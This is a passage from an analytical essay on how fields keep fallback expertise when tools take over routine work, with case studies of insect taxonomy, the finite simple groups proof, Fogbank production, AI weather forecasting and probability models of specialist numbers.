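An ecologist who studies insects often can't tell which species she has caught, because many species look alike until someone dissects them and compares their genitalia under a microscope. She sends the difficult ones to a taxonomist, a scientist who describes, names and identifies species.

The European Union funded the European Red List of Insect Taxonomists, a count of these specialists. CETAF, a network of natural history museums, botanic gardens and research centres, carried it out with the publisher Pensoft and the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). According to the European Commission, they gathered data from scientific articles, databases and institutions, and surveyed more than 1,500 taxonomists about their own expertise. The list's scale is modelled on the one the IUCN uses for threatened species and runs from "Eroded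 Capacity" to "Adequate Capacity".

The count found too little expertise for 41.4% of insect orders, the large divisions such as beetles or flies. That is probably 12 out of 29, since there are about 30 orders. The shortage affected even major groups such as beetles, butterflies and bees. Most of the taxonomists were older men. CETAF's *Who will save us?* calls it a paradox that expertise is poorest in the countries with the most species. This may be partly because a country with three times as many species needs roughly three times as many specialists to cover them equally well.

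An order is a very large unit for a count like this. Beetles are one order, with several hundred thousand named species, and a beetle specialist may know only one family. An order could have fifty specialists and still include a family that nobody in Europe can identify, so the 41.4% figure may leave out many smaller gaps.

The survey also relied on what people said about themselves. Some probably overrated their skill, and some capable amateurs may never have answered. An article from 2005 shows only what its author could do then. A stricter census would send the same unlabelled specimens to several taxonomists and compare their answers, much as the BMJ sent its reviewers papers with planted mistakes. CETAF represents institutions that employ taxonomists, so it has an interest in reporting a shortage, though the shortage may still be real.

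### What DNA and photographs can take over

Ecologists can now identify many insects without a taxonomist. In DNA barcoding, a laboratory reads a short stretch of one gene, usually about 650 letters long, and compares it with a library of sequences from specimens that people have already named. Image classifiers identify insects from photographs, after training on pictures that people have labelled.

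Barcoding does some things better than a taxonomist. It can identify a larva or a single leg, which may lack the features that distinguish adults of different species. It can also count species without naming them, by treating sequences that differ by more than a few per cent as separate species. An ecologist could report, without a taxonomist, that a meadow had 300 kinds of insect ten years ago and has 240 now. But she couldn't say whether a protected species was among those that disappeared, because laws, pest lists and two centuries of field notes refer to insects by name.

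Taxonomists supply the names in the DNA library, including the wrong ones. Suppose a museum has a wrongly labelled beetle. Someone reads its DNA for the library, and someone else photographs it for the training set of an image classifier. Both methods will then give the same wrong name, which will reassure the ecologist even though the match is no evidence that the name is right. To correct the name, someone has to compare the beetle with the type specimen, the individual to which the name officially belongs, and know which differences matter.

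Neither method can name a species that nobody has described. A barcode from such a species has no close match, so the user can see that the identification failed. A classifier that has to choose from a fixed list will instead give the name of whichever species looks most similar. CETAF's *Red List of Insect Taxonomists* estimates that scientists have correctly described 20% of the world's insects. The share is much higher in Europe, where people have collected insects for centuries, but in a tropical forest, most of the species in a trap might have no name.

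With a tool to handle routine identifications, a field could manage with far fewer taxonomists. Those who remained would get only the difficult specimens, and their students would have no easy ones to learn on.

### A proof that few people can follow

In mathematics, a group is a set of moves that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as prime numbers are for whole numbers. According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Mathematicians in many areas use the theorem, but hardly any of them have read the proof.

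Mathematicians proved most of the theorems needed to classify the finite simple groups between 1955 and 1983, according to *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* (Solomon, 1995). Solomon adds that Daniel Gorenstein, who led much of the effort, called it the "Thirty Years War". The proof runs to around 15,000 pages of journal articles, according to pqnelson's personal notes, *Classification of Finite Simple Groups*. Reading it at ten pages every working day would take about six years.

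Aschbacher wrote in *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* that, as far as he could reconstruct events, Solomon supplied the last piece of the proof in the summer of 1980. At least a thousand pages had not yet appeared in print.

Geoffrey Mason wrote a manuscript of about 800 pages on the quasithin groups, which roughly resemble certain small groups of matrices, but he left it unfinished. Over the next twenty years, mathematicians found several gaps in the proof of the classification of the finite simple groups. MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* describes most of them as quickly closed and one as a serious difficulty. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the serious one, the quasithin case, in 2004 with two books totaling about 1,300 pages.

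Some group theorists knew that Mason's manuscript was unfinished, but most users of the theorem did not. A number theorist in 1990 who thought "I would have heard if the proof had a gap" would have been wrong, because the news spread mainly among the people who could have repaired it. Her results survived because the missing case produced no new simple groups. But for two decades she was like Miller's newspaper reader Hyde, who held a belief without knowing that the evidence for it was defective.

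Others besides these two had the background to close the gap, but nobody else did it, perhaps because they preferred problems that would take less than several years. In 2008 Solomon, who had supplied the last piece of the proof in 1980, and Koichiro Harada repaired a smaller omission. A case had dropped out of the proof because of an old miscalculation about one of the 26 exceptions.

Gorenstein, Solomon and Richard Lyons had meanwhile begun a second proof, which pqnelson expects to take about 7,000 pages. At ten pages a day, a newcomer could read it in less than three years, which would make it easier to join the specialists. The second proof also supplies arguments for results that the first had called "well known". MacTutor explains that proofs of these results were scattered through the literature or, worse, missing from it. Readers of the first proof therefore needed to know a specialist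 to follow some of the steps.

The people writing the second proof are also trying to finish it before they grow too old. Gorenstein died in 1992. Lyons and Solomon carried on, younger mathematicians joined them, and ten volumes had appeared by 2023, with more to come. A mathematician early in her career has little reason to spend years re-proving a theorem that everyone already believes, much as Kitcher's chemists have little reason to choose a method that offers no prize.

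A computer-checked proof might help. Georges Gonthier and his colleagues took six years to produce one for an important part of the classification, a theorem whose original proof fills 255 pages. They finished in 2012, and AI systems have since made translating proofs into a form a computer can check much faster. If someone did the same for the rest of the classification, users would no longer have to take a few ageing experts' word that it is true. They would still need somebody who understood the argument if they wanted to adapt its methods to a new problem.

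### A material that nobody could make any more

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for the US Congress, reports that the NNSA had kept few records from the 1980s and that almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left. The factory had stopped work in the 1990s, and workers had since dismantled all of it except a small pilot plant that made test quantities.

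The NNSA knew this from the start and rated Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to build a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to develop a substitute that would be easier to make. All three parts of the plan went wrong:

- The factory opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. The schedule had been unrealistic, and the NNSA and its contractor disagreed about safety rules. It was also the first new factory at Y-12 in 30 years, so people there had little recent practice at building one.
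- The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, and then its money went to other weapons. When work resumed in 2004, the staff learned that certain techniques made a large difference to the quality of the product, but they did less of this work than they had planned.
- The NNSA dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, having made it before. It took up the idea again only in 2007.

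In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, the final batches turned out to have problems. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first warhead came a year late, in September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million for the substitute, and $24 million to keep another plant on standby, which included maintaining the skills of the technicians who would assemble the warheads. (A figure of $92 million also circulates, but it counts the $23 million twice.)

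Lost knowledge explains only part of this. GAO points out that the factory opened a year late, which almost exactly matches the programme's one-year delay. With the full two years to relearn the process, the NNSA might have delivered on time. The $69 million does not include the new factory, which the NNSA would have needed even if every old worker had stayed.

In a list of questions and answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA said that it had never lost the recipe and had met the usual difficulties of starting a complex production line, but conceded that the loss of experienced staff had made the task harder. The agency was answering public criticism and had a strong reason to play down the problem. Still, the two accounts are closer than they sound, because an organization can have the recipe for a material and still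 be unable to make it.

### Why the written records were not enough

The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, citing a 2009 article in a journal of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, reports that staff rebuilt the process for making Fogbank from the old records. The modern process removed more of a certain impurity than the old one had, and Fogbank did not work properly without that impurity. Nobody had written this down in the 1980s because nobody had known it. Once the investigators understood what the impurity did, they worked out how much the material needed, added it in a separate step and measured it.

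Keeping its old workers, the usual lesson drawn from this story, would probably have solved only part of the NNSA's problem. They would probably have made good Fogbank by doing what they had always done, but they had also had bad batches, and they couldn't have explained the impurity's role. Their successors couldn't make good Fogbank for years, but they eventually learned both to make it and to diagnose problems with it.

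MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) had predicted something like this before the programme began. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they argued that designing nuclear weapons takes knowledge that exists in people and not in words, equations or diagrams. If designers stop designing and no new generation learns from them, the weapons will have been uninvented in an important though qualified sense. Anyone who wanted them again would have to do something more like inventing than copying.

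This is tacit knowledge, like an experienced researcher's sense that a curve has the wrong shape. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that people can't pass on through documents alone.

Their historical evidence included the first atomic bomb. In their summary for The Independent, they report the physicist Edward Teller's recollection that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised him not to go to Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy once the uranium or plutonium was ready. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

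American weapons scientists had similar fears. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that laboratories in New Mexico and California were recording their know-how in secret vaults. Scientists at Los Alamos said that without this archive the country might be unable to maintain its weapons in 10 or 20 years, or to resume making them. The failed Fogbank batches came 12 years later. The archive was sensible, but it could store only what somebody knew and thought worth recording.

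Making Fogbank again took real research, which supports MacKenzie and Spinardi on one point. It is weaker evidence for their larger claim that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. Making a material differs from designing a weapon, and the NNSA succeeded within eight years, with a pilot plant, plenty of money and help from across the weapons laboratories and from private companies. Losing the knowledge made production late and expensive. The loss might be more serious in a field where nobody would pay to recover the knowledge.

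Even a field that keeps its experts can lose a way of checking their work. The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, so nobody could try a new material in an exploding warhead. The Navy preferred Fogbank because old test explosions had shown that it worked, and in 2000 computer simulations were too crude to show that a substitute would work too. The staff therefore had to copy Fogbank closely, when they might otherwise have looked for any material that worked.

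### Weather centres that kept their physics

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has been in a better position because it kept its physics-based model running after it adopted an AI model. The physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System, divides the atmosphere into small boxes and uses equations for air movement, heat and moisture to calculate how each box will change. In February 2025 ECMWF also began issuing regular forecasts from an AI model trained on past weather. It said the AI model was up to 20% better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast, but it described the two models as complementary.

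One reason was that, at the launch, the physics-based model had finer detail and forecast more quantities than the AI model. The more important reason, for anyone interested in reserves, was that the AI model couldn't start without the physics-based model.

Every forecast begins from an estimate of the weather now. Instruments don't measure the air everywhere, so ECMWF combines the observations with a short forecast that the physics-based model made a few hours earlier. For a single temperature, the calculation is

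estimate = forecast + K × (observation − forecast), where K = σ_f²/(σ_f² + σ_o²)

Here σ_f² and σ_o² are the variances of the errors in the forecast and the observation. If the forecast is 10°C with a variance of 1, and a poor thermometer reads 12°C with a variance of 4, then K is 0.2 and the estimate is 10.4°C. The real calculation does this for many millions of values together. It also has to account for how a measurement in one place relates to conditions elsewhere, and much of that information comes from the physics.

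The AI model started from this estimate and had learned from decades of similar ones. It was trained mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by feeding old observations into an earlier version of the physics-based model. ECMWF could have switched off the AI model without affecting the physics-based forecasts, but without the physics-based model and everything that goes with it, the AI model would have had nothing to start from the next morning.

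Another argument for keeping physics-based models is that AI models can fail to forecast weather unlike any recorded anywhere. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all tropical cyclones from category 3 to category 5 from the training data of an AI weather model called FourCastNet. The model then badly underestimated category 5 storms. But when they removed the strong storms from only one ocean region, it could still forecast such storms there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Physics-based models can also have trouble with unprecedented weather, since their programmers adjusted parts of them to fit past observations, but their basic equations hold for storms of any strength.

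The American weather service made a similar choice in December 2025. It introduced AI models alongside its physics-based ones, along with a combined system that uses forecasts from both.

This reserve differs from retired experts or a vault of documents because the people who maintain the physics-based model use their skills every day. The forecasts need their work, and newcomers can learn from them on the job. Both models' forecasts can also be checked against the weather within days, so a fault in either model is hard to miss for long. But the models are less independent than they look, because both start from the same estimate of today's weather. If that estimate is wrong, they may agree on the same wrong forecast.

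This arrangement may not last, because researchers have built AI systems that forecast directly from observations. Aardvark Weather was trained on ERA5 but doesn't need a physics-based model to make its forecasts. ECMWF has experimented with GraphDOP, which is trained on observations alone. If such systems become good enough, forecasters will no longer need the physics-based model every day and will keep it only as a backup. Because it takes a supercomputer and a large staff to run, it would then be an obvious target for savings. A centre that wanted to keep it would have to explain its purpose and fund it as a backup.

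### Warning and recovery

| Field | How many could do the work | What gave warning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect taxonomy | Too few for 41.4% of orders | A census | Possible while teachers and specimens remain, but slow |
| Simple groups | Few; two people closed the main gap | Specialists knew that a manuscript was unfinished | Main gap closed after about two decades, second proof incomplete |
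| Fogbank | Almost none of the original staff | A review of risks in 2000, then failed batches in 2007 | Production again in 2008, eight years after the decision |
| Weather forecasting | Working teams at several centres | Daily comparison with the weather | Not needed so far |

The main problem in all of these fields was the time or money needed to act, rather than ignorance. The NNSA listed the risk seven years before the batches failed, and group theorists knew about Mason's manuscript. In both cases, somebody would have had to spend years or millions of dollars on a problem that wasn't yet hurting anyone. A census like the one for insects can make a shortage public, but it doesn't fund jobs.

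The number of remaining experts also predicts recovery less well than one might expect. Fogbank had almost none left, yet production resumed in eight years, while the quasithin gap stayed open for about twenty although several people who understood the subject were alive and working. Money and a deadline made much of the difference, as did the written and physical material that survived. The NNSA had its pilot plant and some records, and Aschbacher and Smith had decades of published theorems to build on. Taxonomists have type specimens in museums, and a student could in principle use them to relearn a neglected family of beetles without a teacher, though much more slowly than with one.

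Somebody wanted each of these recoveries enough to finish it, so they probably make lost skills look easier to regain than they are. Even during an eight-year recovery, the 1,000 scientists in the imagined field would produce 16,000 papers with their faulty tool if each wrote two a year. If the fault affected one kind of data in fifty, about 320 of those papers would be wrong, and the new specialists would have to work out which ones.

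## How small the group of specialists can be

So far, the imagined field of 1,000 scientists has had ten specialists only because ten is a convenient number. The minimum number depends on which part of fallback competence the field is short of. Nobody has measured the relevant rates in a real field, so all the inputs below are assumptions. The arithmetic is still useful because a few of these assumptions affect the answer far more than the rest.

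### Noticing

Suppose each of the 1,000 users has a chance q of spotting and reporting the tool's fault in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that somebody does is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰

which is 63% if q is 0.001 and 10% if q is 0.0001. To reach 95%, q would have to be 0.003.

It hardly matters which users are able to spot a fault. If ten users each have a 0.1 chance of spotting it and the other 990 have none, the chance that somebody does is 65%, about the same as if all 1,000 users had a chance of 0.001. The result depends roughly on the sum of everybody's chances, which is 1 in both cases. So far, this favours the community view.

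But a specialist is unlikely to have a 0.1 chance of noticing a fault that affects only one kind of data in fifty. She can notice it only if her own data trigger it, and if she analyses one kind of data a year, the chance of that is 0.02. Even if ten specialists always recognised the fault when their data triggered it, the chance that at least one of them would notice it within a year would be only 18%. If all 1,000 users could recognise it one time in ten, each user's yearly chance of noticing it (q) would be 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, and the chance that somebody would notice it within a year would be 86%.

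Specialists can avoid this limit by looking for faults in other people's data, as Eklund and colleagues did with brain scans from other laboratories. The one-in-five chance per year in the earlier example of coverage is realistic only for specialists who search this way, or for a fault that affects much of the data.

This result depends most on the chance of recognising the fault. When that chance is close to zero, as it was for ordinary users of the fMRI packages, adding more such users would hardly help.

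### Answering the reports

Users who look harder for faults also raise more false alarms. Suppose 1,000 users each send the specialists two reports a year, and each report takes a specialist 20 hours to work through. That is 40,000 hours of work a year, so at 1,500 working hours per person, the field would need about 27 full-time specialists.

Even 27 specialists would have only 500 spare hours a year between them. If a new version of the tool brought in 500 extra reports, they would need 20 years to clear the backlog, while 30 specialists would need two.

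Ten researchers who each gave a tenth of their time could handle only 75 of the 2,000 reports. If they picked reports at random, a genuine one would have about a 4% chance of getting an answer that year.

This result depends most on how many reports reach the specialists, and users can change that number. Suppose each user, before sending a report, spends half an hour running the tool on invented data with a known answer, and this settles nine reports in ten. The specialists then need 4,000 hours, which is less than three people's work. The users spend 1,000 hours and save the specialists 36,000. However, if the test also led users to drop half of their genuine reports, the 86% chance above would fall to 63%.

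Redoing the work takes few specialists if someone can repair the tool, because the scientists whose papers were affected can then rerun their own analyses. If nobody can repair it, many specialists are needed to analyse the data by another method. At 20 hours per paper, a field that publishes 2,000 papers a year would need the same 27 specialists to do this for all of them.

### Specialists who miss the same thing

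Suppose a genuine report reaches the specialists, and each has a 0.3 chance of finding the cause, independently of the others. (BMJ reviewers found about that share of planted mistakes, though their task was different.) The chance that at least one of n specialists succeeds is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. Eight specialists give 94% and nine give 96%, so a 95% chance requires nine.

Now suppose that the specialists share a blind spot that covers one error in five, perhaps because they all learned from the same textbook. However many of them there are, they can't find the causes of more than 80% of errors. Nine find 77%, and a tenth with the same blind spot adds one percentage point. If the tenth instead comes from another discipline and has a 0.3 chance of finding the cause of any error, including those in the blind spot, the total rises to 84%.

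Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether people who work separately also fail independently. Engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program, running all the versions, and accepting the majority's answer. If each of three versions fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail on the same case only about three times in a million.

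Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar readings, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already passed several million. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases.

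But they often failed together. If the programs have failure rates p₁ to p₂₇ and fail independently, the chance that none fails on a given case is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

If P₀ is the chance that no program fails and P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails, the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post, puts the expected number of joint failures at 127 in the million cases, but the actual number was 1,255. On two cases, eight programs failed together. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 cases, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of the same cases. If these two programs had failed independently at the same rates, they would be expected to fail together less than once.

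Some students had made the same mistakes in reasoning. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is fine in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounded numbers. More than one tested whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Even the student who had worked most on such systems shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

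Knight and Leveson studied one small program, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. They concluded that using several versions of a program may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it.

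The result has since held up for AI. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same problem to AI coding agents, which wrote 69 programs in three languages, 48 of which passed the acceptance test. A post on The Shape of Code reports 424 joint failures for the Rust programs, when 6 were expected. The post also raises the possibility that a shared specification leads people to make the same mistakes, but nobody seems to have tested this.

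The experiment doesn't give a rate for the imagined field, because the programmers in it made errors, whereas specialists look for them. But specialists often look for faults by redoing the analysis, and they can then repeat the mistake they were supposed to catch.

Even without a complete blind spot, the field needs more specialists if some faults are harder to diagnose than others. Suppose each specialist has a 0.55 chance of diagnosing half of the faults and a 0.05 chance of diagnosing the other half, so the average is still 0.3. Nine specialists would then find the cause 68% of the time, instead of the 96% expected if all faults were equally hard, and the field would need 45 of them to reach 95%. The result therefore depends most on the assumption of independence. A field with a few specialists probably gains more by recruiting the next one from a different tradition than by recruiting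 a slightly better one from the same department.

### Losing specialists before their successors are ready

Suppose one specialist in ten leaves each year, and a successor takes five years to train. The chance that a given specialist leaves before a successor is ready is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. If the k specialists leave independently, the chance that all of them leave in that time is 0.41ᵏ. The table compares this with two less favourable cases. In one, training takes ten years. In the other, there is also a 2% chance each year that all the specialists leave at once, for instance because their shared laboratory loses its funding.

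| Specialists at the start | All gone, five-year training | All gone, ten-year training | All gone, five-year training and a shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 65% | 47% |
| 2 | 17% | 42% | 25% |
| 3 | 7% | 28% | 16% |
| 5 | 1% | 12% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

The length of training matters most when there are one to five specialists. With ten, nearly all of the danger comes from the shared risk, which hiring more people in the same laboratory does not reduce. Fogbank shows how much a shared cause can add to the losses. If a tenth of the workers who made it had left each year, about three in ten would still have been there in 2000, eleven years after production stopped. But almost everyone who knew the process had gone, presumably because that work had ended.

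Having just one specialist left is also a low standard. If a field starts with ten specialists and trains nobody, it has about six after five years. Even if they have no blind spot, those six have an 88% chance of diagnosing a fault, compared with 97% for the original ten. The field would need to start with 15 to have about nine left by then.

In software development, a project's truck factor is the smallest number of people who would have to be hit by a truck, or resign, before the project was in serious trouble. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) calculates it from the recorded history of a project's files. The method gives developers credit for creating a file and for changing it later, and takes some away when other people change it. Anyone with enough credit counts as one of the file's authors. The method then repeatedly removes the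 developer who is an author of the most files, until more than half of the files have no author left. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

Suppose a project has 100 files. Ana is the only author of 40 and Ben is the only author of 30. If Ana leaves, 40 files have no author, and if Ben leaves too, 70 have none, so the truck factor is two.

Avelino and colleagues applied this to 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In 65% of the projects the truck factor was one or two. When asked, developers agreed at least partly about who the main authors were in 84% of the usable answers, but accepted the estimated truck factor even in part in only 53%. Writing a file is an imperfect sign of understanding it, since someone who has only read the code may be able to repair it, and its author may have forgotten how it works. The result also depends heavily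 on the rule for who counts as an author.

In *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (2019), Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues found that 315 of 1,932 popular projects had lost all their key people. New developers took over 128 of the 315 (41%), mainly because they used the software themselves. So a field's ordinary users may be the best source of new specialists, if some of them know enough to start.

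### Teaching

A field can replace every specialist who leaves and still lose the skill, if each generation learns it slightly less well than the last. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modeled this loss to explain why the people of Tasmania had so few tools. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

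In the model, N people learn a skill, and all of them try to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most fall short of her, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The average skill changes from one generation to the next by

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

- α is the gap between the best person's skill and the most common result among those who copy her. It is large for a skill that is hard to learn.
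- β measures how widely the learners' results vary.
- N is the number of people who learn from one another.
- 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the skewed bell curve that Henrich used for the learners' results.

Copying loses α. The other term is the gain from copying the best of N people and not an average one, and it grows slowly as N grows. The two balance at a critical number of learners:

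N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

A field needs about 83 learners to keep the skill from declining if α/β is 5, and about 616 if it is 7. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the number of learners needed by 2.7. Ten learners can maintain a skill only if α/β is below 2.9. If all 1,000 scientists learned the skill, they could maintain it as long as α/β was below 7.5.

In *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, Henrich (2006) imagines an archery grandmaster who scores 150 and trains 1,000 novices, most of whom end up scoring between 20 and 40. Here α is 120 and β is 20, so α/β is 6. He asks what would happen if the best student of each class became the next grandmaster, and how that would change if the class shrank to ten. By his formula, the best of 1,000 students scores about 180 on average, so the skill improves. The best of ten scores about 88. If she then teaches a class, her typical student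 should score about −32, which presumably means missing the target.

N therefore counts everyone who learns the skill, including those who never become good at it. The poor archers matter because nobody can tell in advance which novice will become the next master. This is a reason to teach a method to many students even if the field needs only a few specialists in it.

### How far to believe the teaching model

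The anthropologist Dwight Read objected to Henrich's unrealistic assumption that every learner can find and copy the best person in the population. Henrich replied that the assumption works against his own conclusion, because if people can copy only the best person nearby, they learn from a smaller pool and the skill is lost more easily.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) answer in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that the result still depends on the copying rule. If people copy the most common behaviour, or their own parents, population size stops mattering. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents, at least at first.

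Even if this objection is right, a small field can still lose its skills. When each learner copies only one person, regardless of that person's skill, Henrich's formula applies with N = 1. If α/β is 5, average skill falls by the same amount in every generation, whether the field has ten members or 1,000. The critics have weakened the case that larger numbers protect a skill, but not the case that skills decay when people copy them badly.

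Vaesen and colleagues also point out that a group that loses its best teachers may spend longer practising, and that a group with specialised trades may do well with few learners per skill because each has more time to practise. This applies to science at least as well as to toolmaking. Good textbooks and worked examples should also reduce α. If better teaching halved α/β from 5 to 2.5, the critical number would drop from 83 to 7.

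The evidence from real societies is mixed. According to Vaesen and colleagues, the only tools the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making are bone points, which were easy to make. They kept making baskets and bark canoes, which were harder. Henrich compared the most complex tools of various foraging peoples. Given Tasmania's climate, he would have expected the Tasmanian tools to have 27 parts, but he counted seven.

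Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause, such as the risk of food running out. Only two linked larger populations to more complex culture. Both covered societies that produced food, and *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reports the same link in 40 groups of farmers and herders. But larger societies also tend to have more specialised trades, which might explain the link without Henrich's mechanism.

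Experiments haven't settled the matter either. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* reports that Maxime Derex and colleagues invited 366 male students to play a computer game in which they built virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, in groups of two to 16. Larger groups were better at keeping and improving the designs. But Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the same data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that larger groups had done worse.

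In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi did find, in a study of 80 people, that larger groups did better at solving jigsaw puzzles. None of these tasks takes years to learn, and the participants had no tool to do the work for them.

Read instead explained simple toolkits by arguing that practice takes time and people sometimes settle for less skill because more isn't worth the effort. This seems closer to what happens when scientists have a good statistics package. Henrich answers that learners can't know in advance how much time and effort a skill will take, so they copy successful people. But in the imagined field the successful people use the tool, so even if Henrich is right, students who copied them would stop learning the old method.

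The result is most sensitive to the ratio α/β, because it is in the exponent. Nobody seems to have measured this ratio for any scientific skill, so 83 and 616 illustrate how sharply the requirement can rise and are not targets for a real field.

### Putting the numbers together

Teaching aside, a field of 1,000 with these inputs should have about 15 specialists. If it then trained nobody for five years, nine would remain, enough for a 95% chance of diagnosing a fault outside the common blind spot. The specialists should work in more than one institution and come from more than one tradition. They could keep up with the reports only if users settled most of them themselves.

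Suppose the fault affects one kind of data in fifty, and users who meet it recognise it one time in 200. There is a 10% chance that somebody notices it within a year. If there are nine specialists and a fifth of errors fall in their blind spot, they have a 77% chance of finding the cause. The chance that both happen is 7%. An unlimited number of specialists who wait for reports would raise this to 8%. If there were still nine specialists but users recognised the fault one time in ten, it would rise to 66%.

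If the field instead paid those nine specialists to test the tool on every kind of data, and their tests always showed when something was wrong, the figure would be 77% even if the users noticed nothing.
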